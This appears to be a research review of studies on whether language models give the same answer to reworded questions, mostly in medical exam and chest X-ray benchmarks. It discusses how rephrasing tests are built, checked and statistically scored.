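In an early proposal, *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) set out two criteria: a model should be consistent in its correct answers and inconsistent in its wrong ones. A model that met both would be easy to use safely, because any answer that stayed the same under rephrasing would be correct. Current evidence suggests that models fall well short of the second criterion.

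Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, tested five models that a clinic could run on an ordinary computer. Hariprasad took 200 questions each from MedQA (American licensing exams), MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts), and put each one to every model in five styles: original, formal, simplified, direct, and a roleplay in which the model had to answer as a doctor. Consistency was the share of the five answers that matched the most common one, and accuracy was the share of questions for which the most common answer was right. One model, Meditron-7B, was not trained to follow instructions and often gave no usable answer, so the useful comparison is between the other four.

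Gemma 2, from Google, was the most consistent of the four models on every question set, with scores of 0.845 to 0.888. It was also the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. Llama 3.2 scored 0.774 to 0.807 for consistency but was the most accurate, at 49.0% to 65.0%. A clinic that chose by consistency alone would have picked the least accurate model. On MedQA, Gemma 2 gave the same answer all five times on 63.5% of the questions, but its most common answer was right on only 40.0%. So at least 23.5% of the questions got the same failed response five times. A few of those may have been replies with no usable answer, which made up 2.1% of the total.

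Hariprasad concluded that consistency and accuracy were "largely independent". Four models are too few to establish that in general, and with 200 questions some of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (the gap between Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 on MedQA narrowly missed statistical significance). The roleplay style also adds an instruction, so the study did not test rephrasing alone. None of these limitations changes the finding that models can give the same wrong answer under different wordings. Hariprasad also worries that a doctor who sees the same wrong diagnosis under every wording will take the repetition as a sign of confidence. That seems plausible to us, but no doctors took part in the study.

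*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, a much larger comparison, found that the relationship between consistency and accuracy depends on model size. It tested 34 models on six general benchmarks, with five rephrasings of each question. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79). Part of the negative correlation probably comes from models whose answers hardly depended on the questions. Six of the small models had almost identical scores on each benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, as would happen if they picked the same option number every time. All the models in Hariprasad's study were small, so its result should not be assumed to apply to large ones.

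SAIL Lab faced the same problem when it ranked medical image models. MedGemma-1.5-4B had a flip rate of only 0.8% on the Vietnamese X-rays, as did LLaVA-Rad on the Spanish ones. SAIL Lab left both results out of the averages because the model had answered "Yes" to more than 98% of the original questions in each case. Those averages put the two models fourth and fifth of six. If the results had counted, MedGemma-1.5-4B would have come first with an average flip rate of 8.7%, and LLaVA-Rad second with 9.3%, ahead of MedGemma-27B at 9.5%. The 98% rule would still miss a model that answers "Yes" to 90% of questions regardless of the image.

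### Larger models, reasoning and second opinions

Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to find by asking again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 16 times in the same words and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same. In larger Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors were about as common as in smaller ones or slightly more common, while other errors were much rarer. A detector that looks for disagreement between answers worked well on the other errors but did about as badly as guessing on self-consistent ones, since those answers don't disagree.

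Reasoning can make a model right more often while also making its wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using eight answers per problem. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51%. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Althoubi also cites Ding (2026), who found that on hard science questions where more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time.

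Tan and Althoubi both repeated the same wording, so their results apply to rephrasing only by analogy. Some errors that persist when the wording is repeated may disappear when it changes, but how many is not known.

Asking a different model is another way to look for consistent errors, but the evidence on how well it works appears to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In that study, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

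The 9.6% figure covers every question the first model failed, including those the second got right, whereas the 87% figure covers only models that failed. A short list of options also makes matching errors more likely. A second model will therefore catch many errors, but when it fails too, it may well fail in the same way. Choosing a model from another company seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between model families than within them, but the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim hardly changed.

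### The same answer without the X-ray

A model can also be consistent because it makes little use of the evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this in PSF-Med by replacing the X-ray with a blank image and, separately, with an X-ray of a different patient. They used 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present in American X-rays:

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
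|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B changed its answer under rephrasing about half as often as the 4B model, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time. Some of its consistency may therefore come from the text of the question. For example, most patients do not have a pneumothorax, so a model can learn to answer "No" when asked about one without using the X-ray.

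Answers that often match those given for a blank image can still be correct. On 1,842 questions with verified labels, MedGemma-27B was the more accurate of the two, at 74.8% against 71.2%. The figures also depend on how common each finding is. If one patient in ten has a finding, a perfect model would give a different answer for only 18% of swapped X-rays. At that rate, a model that always answered "No" would be 90% accurate and perfectly consistent, but would miss every patient with the finding. A test of an image model therefore also needs the blank image and separate error rates for patients with and without the finding.

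Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret the results as a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. Three models are weak evidence for that, and CheXagent does not fit, since it flipped most often but relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B did. Their test with a blank image suggests the opposite, that the image made answers more consistent. With a blank image, the flip rate on questions about presence was 44.3% for MedGemma-4B and 15.2% for MedGemma-27B, in both cases higher than with the real X-ray. One would expect this if the image widened the gap between "Yes" and "No".

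The flip rates in this comparison come from a subset of the benchmark and do not match other tables in the same paper. The table for all the American X-rays reverses the order, with 10.6% for MedGemma-27B and 6.7% for the 4B model. Another table gives 8.1% for the 27B model and 15.6% for the 4B, and SAIL Lab's August ranking gives 6.4% and 8.3%. Some of the difference comes from whether flips are counted per question or per rephrasing, but that is unlikely to explain the reversal. The blank-image result is better supported, because a separate breakdown of questions about presence gives 84.3% for MedGemma-27B and 68.2% for the 4B model, close to the figures in the main comparison.

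## How a rephrasing test is built and scored

A rephrasing test puts several wordings of the same question to a model and counts how often its answer changes. The tester chooses the questions, rewords them, confirms that the meaning has stayed the same, and decides what counts as a different answer. A mistake at any step can produce changes that have nothing to do with the model, or hide changes that do. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) documents each step of a test of 16 medical and general-purpose models, so it shows how such a test works and where it can go wrong.

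### Intended use and real wordings

A test should start from the system's intended use, meaning its intended task, users and setting, because this determines which changes of answer matter. If a chatbot tells patients how urgently to seek care, a change from "see a doctor this week" to "go to hospital now" counts as a flip, but a change in the explanation that follows does not.

The tester should also run the system in the form people will use. Alkaeed and colleagues ran their models in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits to save memory, then reran eight of them at the usual 16 bits. They describe the effect of compression as small, and for most models it was, but on one question set Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7% of rephrasings when compressed and 3% at 16 bits.

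The next step is to collect real wordings, for example from patients' messages, pupils' questions or recorded emergency calls. People leave out details, misspell drug names and put the question in the middle of a story. Models tend to write tidier paraphrases, and sometimes ones that nobody would write. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), an audit based on machine-made paraphrases, a model replaced "calm" with "pacify" and produced the phrase "trying to pacify the NAME2 down" (NAME2 stands for a person). One annotator rejected the paraphrase as unrealistic and another accepted it.

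Alkaeed and colleagues used a model to reword 100 American medical licensing exam questions from MedQA and 100 questions about diagnosis from DiagnosisQA. They left a comparison with human-written paraphrases to future work. Their results therefore describe reworded exam questions, which may differ a good deal from what a patient types. Faghih and colleagues, who also used machine-written paraphrases, expect real questions to cause at least as much instability because real wording varies more. That seems likely, but it would need to be tested with real questions.

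### Writing the rephrasings

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote ten versions of each of Alkaeed's 200 questions, one for each type of rewording. The types were spelling out abbreviations, introducing abbreviations, changing clinical language to everyday language, changing everyday language to clinical language, reordering sentences, switching from active to passive voice, reframing the question, imitating the style of medical notes, changing the layout, and cutting redundant words. The model was instructed not to change any clinical fact, including numbers, negation, timing, severity, doses and the side of the body. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

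Under its instructions, GPT-4o-mini also had to leave a question unchanged if it could not safely apply a type of rewording. Software checked for copies and near-copies and allowed up to three attempts to replace them. Any remaining copies would have lowered the measured flip rate, because identical questions always got the same answer under the scoring method. Faghih and colleagues were stricter and discarded every paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

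A tester also has to choose the rephrasings before seeing the tested models' answers. Someone who keeps only the rephrasings that cause errors learns how badly a model can fail, but not how often an ordinary user would see a failure. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, had two judges check each rephrasing for the same meaning, the same constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The researchers dropped any rephrasing that either judge rejected. They did not repair rejected rephrasings or use the tested models' answers to decide which ones to keep.

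### Checking that the meaning survived

The simplest way to check whether two texts mean the same thing is to compute a similarity score from their numerical representations. This works poorly in medicine. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar although they mean opposite things.

They used entailment instead. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Pneumonia in the left lung" entails "pneumonia", but "pneumonia" does not entail "pneumonia in the left lung", so a rephrasing that drops the side of the body fails in one direction. Two texts that entail each other mean the same. Software can estimate this with a model trained to give the probability that one text entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For an original question p and a rephrasing p′, Alkaeed and colleagues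 required

P(p entails p′) ≥ 0.85 and P(p′ entails p) ≥ 0.85

and a low probability of contradiction in both directions. At least two of three entailment models had to accept the pair. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90 and chose 0.85 because the number of rephrasings that model judges accepted levelled off there.

Next, two model judges, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, reviewed the rephrasings that had passed, and so did a clinician who could not see their verdicts. The clinician then looked again at those the judges had rejected and reinstated some of them:

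| Stage | Rephrasings remaining |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini writes ten versions of 200 questions | 2,000 |
| Entailment models accept | 1,776 |
| Model judges accept | 1,753 |
| Clinician reinstates 8 | 1,761 |

The clinician rejected only 15 of the 1,776 rephrasings, less than 1%. Altered meanings can therefore explain very little of a flip rate of 7% or more, although a second clinician might have been stricter. It is harder to rule out that the entailment models discarded valid rephrasings, because the clinician did not review the 224 they removed. These models can wrongly reject everyday wordings of clinical terms. If that happened often, the test lost some of the rephrasings most likely to cause flips.

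A check that works for one kind of rewording may not work for another. In *Say It Another Way*, annotators judged 33% to 92% of paraphrases valid, depending on the type of change and the model that wrote them. Using the same model for several jobs is another risk. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged whether they were equivalent, and was one of the 13 models under test. The researchers added an entailment check and had people review about 1,250 pairs. The reviewers agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of pairs, and a stricter check with several judges did not change the conclusions. Even so, a doubtful share of 2% to 8% would be too high for a test that has to distinguish a flip rate of 3% from one of 5%.

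### When the answer ought to change

An equivalence check compares what two questions state, but wording can carry other information. A patient who writes "I think my heart sort of skipped, maybe" is less sure of the symptom than one who writes "I have palpitations", so it is reasonable for a model to ask the first patient a follow-up question. Everyday words are also often less precise than medical terms. "Stomach pain" can mean pain anywhere in the abdomen, while "epigastric pain" means pain just below the breastbone. Wording can also suggest who is asking. A nurse and a worried parent who ask about the dose of a drug should get the same number, but the parent may also need a warning.

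A small change in wording can alter the question. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) asked seven models to rate the creativity of humans and of AI systems from 1 to 7. In Chinese, the models rated *rénlèi* ("humans" or "humankind") about 1.7 points above AI systems, but *yí gè rén* ("a person") only 0.2 points above. Both ratings may be reasonable answers to slightly different questions, because humankind includes every great composer, while "a person" can be read as an ordinary individual.

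A tester can deal with some of this by writing down in advance which part of the answer must stay the same, such as the dose or the level of urgency, and letting tone and detail vary. Giving the same rephrasings to qualified people also helps. If clinicians change their advice when the wording changes, a model that does the same is not necessarily wrong.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using instructions on how to grade chatbot answers. They gave reworded versions of the instructions to ten human graders and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders reached 0.80. Part of the disagreement came from differences between the graders themselves, but the figure shows that perfect agreement would be an unrealistic standard.

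Legitimate changes matter much more for a chatbot that answers patients in its own words than for Alkaeed's exam questions, which have fixed options and one correct answer.

### Three measures from one set of answers

Alkaeed and colleagues calculate three measures for each question and average each measure over all questions. In the formulas, V(p) is the set of accepted rephrasings of question p, |V(p)| is the number of these rephrasings, and M(p) is the model's answer to p.

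Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS) is the share of a question's rephrasings that change the answer:

MVS(p) = (1 / |V(p)|) × Σ 1[M(p′) ≠ M(p)]

The sum runs over all rephrasings p′, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false. The average MVS is a per-paraphrase flip rate that weights every question equally, however many of its rephrasings passed the checks.

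Confidence variation (ΔC) is the average change in the model's confidence:

ΔC(p) = (1 / |V(p)|) × Σ |C(p) − C(p′)|

Here C is the probability of the chosen option after rescaling the probabilities of the five options so that they add up to 1.

Worst-case instability (WCI) records whether the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. If s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

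WCI(p) = highest s − lowest s

over the original and all its rephrasings. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a model chooses B for the original question and for seven of nine rephrasings, but C for the other two. MVS is 2/9, or 22%, and WCI is 1. If the model had chosen D for the original and seven rephrasings, and C for two, MVS would still be 22%, but WCI would be 0 because every answer was wrong.

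The 16 models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Their results covered these ranges across the two question sets:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasings that changed the answer (MVS) | 7% | 17% |
| Average change in confidence (ΔC) | 4 points | 9 points |
| Questions on which correctness changed at least once (WCI) | 15% | 37% |

WCI is misleading unless it is read alongside accuracy. The lowest WCI was 15%, for Qwen2.5 1.5B on MedQA, where the model answered only 29% of the original questions correctly (guessing would give 20%). Rephrasing changed 11% of its answers, but WCI does not count changes from one wrong option to another. The highest WCI was 37%, for Qwen3 8B Biomedical on the same questions, where it was the most accurate model at 72%.

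All-wordings accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly under every wording tested, would have been more useful. Alkaeed and colleagues do not report it, but their figures give a range for it. If correctness changed on 37% of questions, Qwen3 8B Biomedical answered at most 63% correctly under every wording. The minimum is 35%, which would be the share if it had answered all of that 37% correctly in their original wording.

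Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes in both question sets. Replacing clinical language with everyday language was also very disruptive, especially on MedQA. Changing abbreviations and switching from active to passive voice were the least disruptive. PSF-Med showed a similar pattern for framing. The result for everyday language is harder to interpret, because those rephrasings are also the most likely to lose some clinical precision.

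Additional medical training made no clear difference to how often models changed their answers. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven medical models with general models of the same family and size on both question sets. The flip rates differed significantly in only one of the 14 comparisons, where MedQwen2.5 7B changed its answer on MedQA 5 percentage points more often than Qwen2.5 7B. Fourteen comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about half the time, and the researchers did not correct for this. With about 100 questions in each set, the test could also have missed moderate differences.

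The models' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 90% confidence on MedQA but answered 40% of the questions correctly. All 16 models were small and answered without reasoning first, so their flip rates should not be applied to the leading current models.

### Does the scoring method create the flips?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. One common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters and take the highest, without having the model write an answer. If a prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", every option letter becomes improbable as the next token, and the most probable letter may not be the one the model would have written.

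Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Under probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the model wrote its answers and a model judge compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average correlation between templates in their rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

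Scoring by fixed rules can work well if the rules are good. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the scoring software recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and its results were about as stable as the model judge's.

This is strong evidence that poor scoring can exaggerate the effect of a prompt on average accuracy, but weaker evidence about individual questions. Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was identical across the templates for 73% of questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On the other 27%, correctness changed at least once even with people doing the grading, though Hua and colleagues take the results as confirmation that templates have little effect.

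Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge show how both findings can be true. Its average accuracy hardly changed between templates, yet its correctness changed on 14% of the questions that people graded. Much of the 88% stability on SimpleQA could come from questions the model got wrong every time, because those answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, which was right on only about 16% of SimpleQA questions in the tests by Faghih and colleagues.

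The templates changed only the instructions around the question, such as whether the options had letters or numbers, so the study does not establish how much rephrasing the question itself matters.

Alkaeed and colleagues' results are open to some doubt because they scored answers by the probabilities of the option letters, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. They kept the instructions and options fixed, which removes the main source of error in Hua's experiment, but a rephrased question could still change how a model would begin its reply. Only a rerun with written answers would show how many of the changes in answers remain. Faghih and colleagues graded written answers and still found that rephrasing changed the grade of up to 23% of questions, so scoring by probability cannot fully explain the inconsistency.

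### Format failures and unreliable judges

Rewording can also change the format of an answer. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models on 150 requests with five variants each. When a request called for a single label or option, rewording it often led the models to reply in conversational prose. About 78% of the replies to these reworded requests fell outside the set of allowed answers, even at temperature zero. Software that looks for an exact match marks such a reply as wrong even if its content is right.

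*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) scored content and format separately. Eight models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and returned the result in JSON, a format that other software can read. One rewording of the instructions reduced the share of usable JSON from Qwen2.5-7B from 99% to 31%, but the category still matched the one it gave under the original instructions 94% of the time. When the researchers ran the original prompt three times, the model produced usable JSON in all three runs for 98% of articles, so random variation between runs cannot explain the drop.

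Whether a format failure matters depends on the intended use. A person can read a correct diagnosis in an untidy reply, but a hospital system that requires JSON might lose the diagnosis. A test of that system should count the loss as a failure, though not as a flip.

A language model can grade untidy replies, but its grades may depend on how its instructions are worded. Subasic and colleagues gave five models several equivalent versions of their grading instructions. Repeated grades agreed with a kappa of 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same, but agreement across the reworded versions averaged 0.40, half the figure for the human graders. Agreement across versions was higher for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence provided (0.69) than for judging the overall quality of a conversation (0.26).

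These results do not overturn those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed their results, and people's grades closely matched the judge's. But in Subasic's test, grading correctness on a scale from 1 to 5 gave a kappa of only 0.47, even with a correct answer to compare against. A tester who relies on a model judge should therefore check a sample of its verdicts against human ones and repeat the grading with reworded instructions.

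### Separating wording from chance

To separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation, a tester has to run each wording several times and compare how much answers differ between wordings with how much they differ between repeats of the same wording.

For a yes/no question, the calculation is simple. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under another. The rate at which answers to different wordings disagree, minus the average rate at which repeated answers to the same wording disagree, is

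excess disagreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4, answers to the two wordings disagree 58% of the time. Two answers to the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the first wording and 48% for the second, an average of 33%. Changing the wording therefore adds 25 percentage points of disagreement, which is (0.9 − 0.4)².

Alkaeed and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, which makes repeated runs unnecessary but hides how far rephrasing shifts the probabilities. If rephrasing moves the probability of "Yes" from 51% to 49%, this method records a flip. If a chatbot picks its answers at random according to those probabilities, a user would notice almost no difference, because answers to the two wordings would disagree only 0.04 percentage points more often than two answers to the same wording. Tests of such a chatbot need repeated runs at the temperature it will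 use.

A test that only repeats the same wording can miss much of a model's inconsistency. In Tian's study, each model rated humans and AI systems on eight qualities, such as creativity and trustworthiness, with four wordings and five or eight repetitions. The reliability of a single rating across repeats was 0.93 for the typical model, on a scale where 1 means that repeats always agree. But the difference between the ratings for humans and for AI systems had an average correlation of only 0.53 across wordings.

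The first of those figures describes single ratings and the second describes differences between ratings, so they measure slightly different things. Tian also compared the differences from odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats, which correlated at 0.98. That figure is fairer to compare with 0.53, although each half also averaged over all four wordings, which makes agreement easier. The gap is still large, but some of it may reflect changes in meaning, since the wordings described the scale differently and one English version referred to a human as "it".

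Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, apply the same distinction to medical diagnosis. They take their terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which repeatability is agreement under the same conditions and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. They ran three models 100 times on each of 608 cases with each of five prompts, then compared the average response to each prompt so that chance differences largely cancelled out. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility was correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The prompts asked for different styles of reasoning, such as intuitive or probabilistic, so the study tested more than rephrasing. It also measured agreement in meaning with a similarity score, which can miss the difference between having a symptom and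 denying it.

### How many observations a test really contains

Suppose a test compares a model's answers to 6,200 rephrasings with its answers to the 1,500 original questions. These comparisons are not independent, because answers to rephrasings of the same question tend to flip together. If the model's "Yes" and "No" are almost equally probable for a question, several of its rephrasings are likely to change the answer. All rephrasings of a question are also compared with the same original answer, so if only the original wording gets "Yes", every rephrasing counts as a flip.

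A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations would give the same precision:

effective observations = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of observations is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of pairs, m is the average number of rephrasings per question, and ρ is the correlation between flips on the same question. With 6,200 pairs from 1,500 questions, m is about 4.13. If we assume ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 3.13 × 0.3 = 1.94, which leaves about 3,200 effective observations. For a measured flip rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points.

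Alkaeed's results suggest that a correlation of 0.3 is a realistic assumption. The paper gives the mean and standard deviation of MVS across questions, which imply correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. At 0.3, the 1,761 rephrasings are worth only about 530 independent observations. For Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, the flip rate of 7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 10%. Treating every rephrasing as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 5% to 9%.

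By the same formula, new questions add more information than extra rephrasings. With a correlation of 0.3, ten rephrasings of each of 1,500 questions give 15,000 pairs but only about 4,100 effective observations, while two rephrasings of each of 7,500 questions give the same number of pairs and about 11,500 effective observations. No number of rephrasings can get more than 5,000 effective observations out of 1,500 questions. Extra rephrasings are still useful for finding questions whose answers flip only rarely, and showing that a dangerous failure is rare takes many more trials than estimating an average.

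A tester can avoid assuming a correlation by using a cluster bootstrap. Software draws 1,500 questions at random from the original 1,500, allowing repeats, and keeps all the rephrasings of each question it draws. It then recalculates the flip rate, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Talked Out of the Truth* used this method for the rates at which models gave in to user pressure. The paper also found that the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of the same kind, so the kind of pressure mattered more than its exact wording.

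If ten questions concern the same X-ray, their answers may all depend on how the model reads that image, so the tester should draw whole X-rays, each with all its questions, rather than single questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* grouped 262 prompts into 34 families in this way and ran each paraphrase four times. It detected no reliable effect of paraphrasing in four models, but with only 34 families it could have missed a modest effect.

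## Health care: what rephrasing does to medical answers

Two thirds of American physicians now use language models, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) note in *First, do NOHARM*. One in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) cite in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Physicians and patients word their questions very differently, so results for one group may not hold for the other. The most precise measurements of the effects of rephrasing come from yes/no questions that a clinician might ask about an X-ray. Researchers know less about the effects of rephrasing questions from patients, who are the least able to check an answer.

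### Clinicians asking about X-rays

In August 2026 SAIL Lab published flip rates for five models on the 1,500 hardest yes/no questions in PSF-Med, with about four rephrasings of each. It ran Claude Opus 5 twice, with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of rephrasings that changed the answer:

| Model | American X-rays | Spanish | Vietnamese | All (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
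| Kimi K3 | 6.8% | 3.1% | 8.0% | 5.7% (5.1–6.3) |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 2.4% | 5.1% | 5.9% (5.4–6.5) |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | 9.3% | 5.8% | 10.6% | 8.4% (7.7–9.1) |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning | 7.9% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 9.5% (8.8–10.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.9% | 3.8% | 17.7% | 9.7% (9.0–10.5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 16.2% | 11.1% (10.4–11.9) |

This is a stress test, so the figures don't show how often these models flip on an average question. But they may be closer to ordinary rates than the word "hardest" suggests. In the PSF-Med paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the hardest questions by how often a range of models had flipped on them, and one model flipping on a question is a weak predictor of whether another will. Questions that older models flipped on may therefore be only slightly harder than average for Kimi K3. The standings don't include these five models' rates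 on the full benchmark, which would show whether this is so. They also leave out every model released since SAIL Lab last updated them on 16 August.

The intervals treat each rephrasing as independent, but with the correlation of 0.3 assumed in the previous section, they should be about 40% wider. With the wider intervals, Kimi K3 and GPT-5-mini would still be clearly steadier than the rest. The difference between Claude Opus 5 with and without reasoning would no longer be convincing, but there is no sign that reasoning made the model steadier overall.

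The models' ranking also depends on where the images come from. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped less often than any other model on the American X-rays and more often than any other on the Spanish ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's flip rate was more than four times as high on Vietnamese images as on Spanish ones. A hospital that chose a model from the overall column could easily pick the wrong one for its own patients.

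The August standings do not report accuracy, which is a serious gap for GPT-5-mini. In an earlier run on the hardest questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the model answered 52.0% correctly for the American images, 9.2% for the Vietnamese and 5.6% for the Spanish. Random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 5.6% nearly always gives the opposite of the answer key, either because it misses the findings or because the key is unreliable for those questions. If the August run was similar, the 2.4% flip rate on Spanish images mostly reflects answers that stayed wrong. GPT-5-mini had also judged which rephrasings were equivalent, which may have lowered its flip rate, since a model that treats two questions as the same is perhaps more likely to answer them alike.

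*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between strong and weak models. The researchers gave eight models 1,000 American chest X-rays, each with text from the patient's record, and asked whether each case was normal or abnormal. Each model received the task in four wordings that imitated different styles of clinical documentation. The researchers measured agreement between the four answers with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement. In one experiment they removed the image or the text, or replaced one of them with material from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In another they added up to five irrelevant earlier reports, such as one on a knee X-ray.

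| Model | Agreement, conflicting or missing material | Agreement, irrelevant reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MedGemma | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The two experiments used different prompts, so the columns are not directly comparable. Within each column, the wording hardly affected the strong models, but Janus-Pro's answers to the four wordings agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

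Much of this steadiness may come from the text and not the X-ray. GPT-5 was right in 83% of cases with both image and text, 83% with the text alone, and 67% with the image alone. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. Qwen-2 VL had the highest agreement in the first experiment but did no better than guessing when given only the image. The blank-image test in PSF-Med suggested that MedGemma-27B also relied on the text. Relying on the text can be reasonable when a radiologist has already described the findings in it. But a doctor who wants an independent second reading of an X-ray may get the radiologist's reading back, however the question is worded.

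### Exam questions in seven forms

For medical questions without images, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) built *ReMedQA*, a benchmark of 3,154 exam questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general test of knowledge. They put each question to 11 models in seven forms. One of the questions asks what a heart muscle cell needs in order to relax, and the correct option is an outflow of calcium ions. Besides the original, the forms were:

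- the correct option moved to position D
- options without letters
- options with Roman numerals
- an instruction to pick the three incorrect options
- the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options"
- no options, so that the model had to write its own answer

*ReMedQA* measures the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven forms (ReAcc) and the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong (ReCon).

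| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all seven (ReAcc) | Same in all seven (ReCon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had almost the same average accuracy. But the share of questions answered correctly in all seven forms was 8.5 percentage points higher for GPT-OSS-120B.

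One form accounts for much of the gap between the first two columns. GPT-5-mini scored between 81% and 91% in six of the forms but only 64% when the correct option was missing, so it could not have been right in all seven on more than 64% of the questions. Rejecting every option is arguably a different and harder task than recognising the right one. The test also varies the format far more than the wording, and Cocchieri and colleagues list paraphrases among the changes they have not yet tried. The 58% for GPT-5-mini therefore does not mean that rephrasing would change its answers to the other 42%. Each model answered each form only once, and the reasoning models ran at their default temperature, so some of the changes in their answers will be due to chance.

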